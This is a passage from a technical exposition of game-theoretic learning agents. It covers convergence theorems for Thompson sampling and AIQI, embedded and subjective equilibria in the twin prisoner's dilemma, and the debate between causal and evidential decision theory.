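Players who explore can correct such beliefs. If every player's policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in the oracle's environment class $\mathcal M^O$, and a program with the oracle can compute each policy, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ the probability that a given player is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein stated this theorem in 2016.

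The proof treats each player separately. Player $i$'s environment $\mu_i$ belongs to $\mathcal M^O$, so the single-agent guarantee applies. A large gap is unlikely when the expected gap is small. For example, if a player's expected gap is 0.001, the probability that its gap is 0.1 or more is at most 1%. With three such players, the probability that at least one has a gap that large is at most 3%.

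Thompson sampling meets the conditions if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can compute them to any accuracy. The usual simplicity-based weights sum to less than 1, so drawing an environment from them would sometimes fail. Wyeth and colleagues show that Thompson samplers with suitable weights belong to the same class as the policies they are learning about. If the oracle is limit computable, the samplers' policies are too. The game need not repeat, and the players need not know they have opponents.

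Kim and Lee extend their theorem about AIQI to games in a similar way. They assume that each player's lists of return-predictors contain the correct one, which now depends on every player's policy, including the random actions. AIQI's strong guarantee then holds in each player's personal environment, so the players converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. Thompson sampling's guarantee holds only in mean, but it covers every $\varepsilon>0$, whereas AIQI's covers only the $\varepsilon$ that the designer chose in advance.

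Exploration can also end cooperation permanently. Suppose an AIQI agent with $\tau=0.001$ has learned to cooperate with a grim-trigger player. Exploration makes it defect with probability 0.0005 per round, so it will trigger retaliation after about 2,000 rounds on average. From then on, its best option is to defect forever and earn 1 per round instead of 2. The global gap does not include past mistakes, so permanent mutual defection still meets the theorem's criterion for success.

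Exploring players also do not learn a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out that the players typically do not learn how to respond in situations they never reach, and that this is unavoidable when they do not know the environment.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself and knows this. It cares only about its own payoff. Should it cooperate?

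Nash reasoning holds the other player's policy fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3p+(1-p)=1+2p$. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is, so both twins defect and each gets 1.

An embedded agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe updates on its own action before it predicts the other's. Let $p_C$ be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and $p_D$ the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. Then

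$$\text{value of cooperating}=2p_C,\qquad \text{value of defecting}=1+2p_D.$$

The agent cooperates if $p_C-p_D$ exceeds 1/2. For exact twins that always act alike, $p_C=1$ and $p_D=0$, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. If the other player instead makes the same choice with probability $m$, whichever action the agent takes, cooperating is still better as long as $m$ is above 3/4.

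A referee who sends the players private signals could not achieve this. In a correlated equilibrium, the signals link the players' actions, but a player who ignores its signal does not expect the other player to act differently as a result, so defecting would still raise its payoff by 1.

### Subjective and embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium to describe what such agents converge to. One is the $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own joint mixture $\rho_i$, and $\rho_i$ is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution over that player's histories. Players may hold different beliefs about what would follow actions they do not take.

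In the exact version, $\varepsilon$ is zero. If both twins always cooperate, an exact forecast gives defection a probability of zero, so ordinary conditional probability can't determine what the twin would do if the agent defected. Meulemans and colleagues determine this by taking a limit. Under a forecast that gives mutual cooperation a probability of $1-\eta$ and mutual defection a probability of $\eta$, the twin certainly defects if the agent does. This holds for every positive $\eta$ and remains true in the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium.

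An embedded equilibrium requires the players to agree about untaken actions. Nature or a designer fixes a common prior $q$ over a list of possible universes, which must include the true one. To predict what follows an action, players use the true probabilities if the actual policies give that action positive probability, and $q$ otherwise. Each policy must be a best response given these predictions. If $q$ reflects the fact that twins act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If $q$ instead leaves the other players' policies unchanged, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium, and twins must defect.

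The convergence theorems for embedded Bayes-optimal agents in known repeated games have different conditions:

| Result | What the mixtures must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Convergence to an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium | A grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty |
| Play becomes $\varepsilon$-close to that of an $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium | The same, and all players must use the same mixture |

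The grain of uncertainty is easy to ensure, so the grain of truth is the only demanding condition in the first row. The shared mixture in the second row is a strong extra condition because it requires separate agents to start with identical beliefs. Without it, a subjective embedded equilibrium may produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces, as Meulemans and colleagues prove. Kalai and Lehrer's step from subjective to true equilibrium therefore does not hold here in general. In games where players have private histories or do not know the rewards, a grain of truth guarantees only a correlated form of the subjective equilibrium, and $k$-step planners also need the off-policy condition to get close to it.

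### Learning that the other player is a twin

Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents, or twins, that do not know they are identical. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being its twin and $1-\alpha$ to it being a stranger whose policy is drawn independently from the prior over policies. Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a twin and loses 1 if it is a stranger, so an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely to be a twin.

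Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects for the first $k$ rounds when the other player does too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a twin is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

It rises because twins always act alike, whereas strangers do so only by coincidence. For example, suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and policies that always defect have prior weight 0.05. Suppose also that in each new round, half of the other policies that have defected so far cooperate for the first time.

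| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Probability of a twin | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.175 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.279 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.397 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fifth round and never defect again. But if $\alpha$ is 0.04, the probability they assign to facing a twin never rises above 0.46, and they defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and in both cases the agents really are twins. The theorem guarantees convergence, but whether they get a payoff of 2 or 1 depends on the prior.

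Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a large $\alpha$, because a description of two identical agents is about half as long as one of two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to expect copies to cooperate. It is less useful for agents that are merely similar, because the agent must also judge how often their choices will agree.

### The dispute over evidential reasoning

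Philosophers who defend causal decision theory, such as David Lewis, hold that an agent should defect against its twin, because its choice has no effect on the twin's and defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the twin does. In their view, an agent that cooperates because cooperating would be good news about the twin mistakes a sign of a good outcome for a means of getting one.

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, argues that causal decision theory also has problems, and constructs cases in which it leads an agent to make choices that are inconsistent over time. Another common defence of the evidential theory is that evidential twins get 2 each, while causal twins get 1 each. Causal theorists can reply that this compares two different situations. They can say that the evidential agent does better because its twin cooperates, and that it would have done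 even better by defecting. Evidential theorists answer that an exact twin would have defected too, so the agent never had the option of defecting against a cooperative twin.

Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria, on which Meulemans and colleagues build, also allow a player's beliefs about the others to vary with its own action. But Spohn justifies cooperation with a theory in which players' decision processes can be causally linked, so cooperation need not rest on evidential reasoning alone.

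The causal critics are right that an agent can misread its own action as evidence. The robot from the matched sets did this when it took its deliberate button presses as a sign that the machine was generous. The twin case favours the evidential side more, because the twins share the same deliberation. For two AI systems built from the same base model but placed in different situations, which side is right depends on how closely their reasoning matches.

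Convergence theorems cannot settle the dispute, because twins who always cooperate never observe what would happen if one of them defected. Both views are therefore compatible with perfect forecasts of what the twins actually do.

Agents with separate beliefs about themselves and the world can even come to cooperate for causal reasons, if they do not know the structure of the game. Meulemans and colleagues replace the hypothesis "the other player is my twin" with the hypothesis that the environment copies the agent's action, and give it the same prior weight $\alpha$. The calculation is the same, so the agents again start to cooperate when $\alpha$ is large enough. Each then cooperates forever, falsely believing that this causes the other to cooperate.
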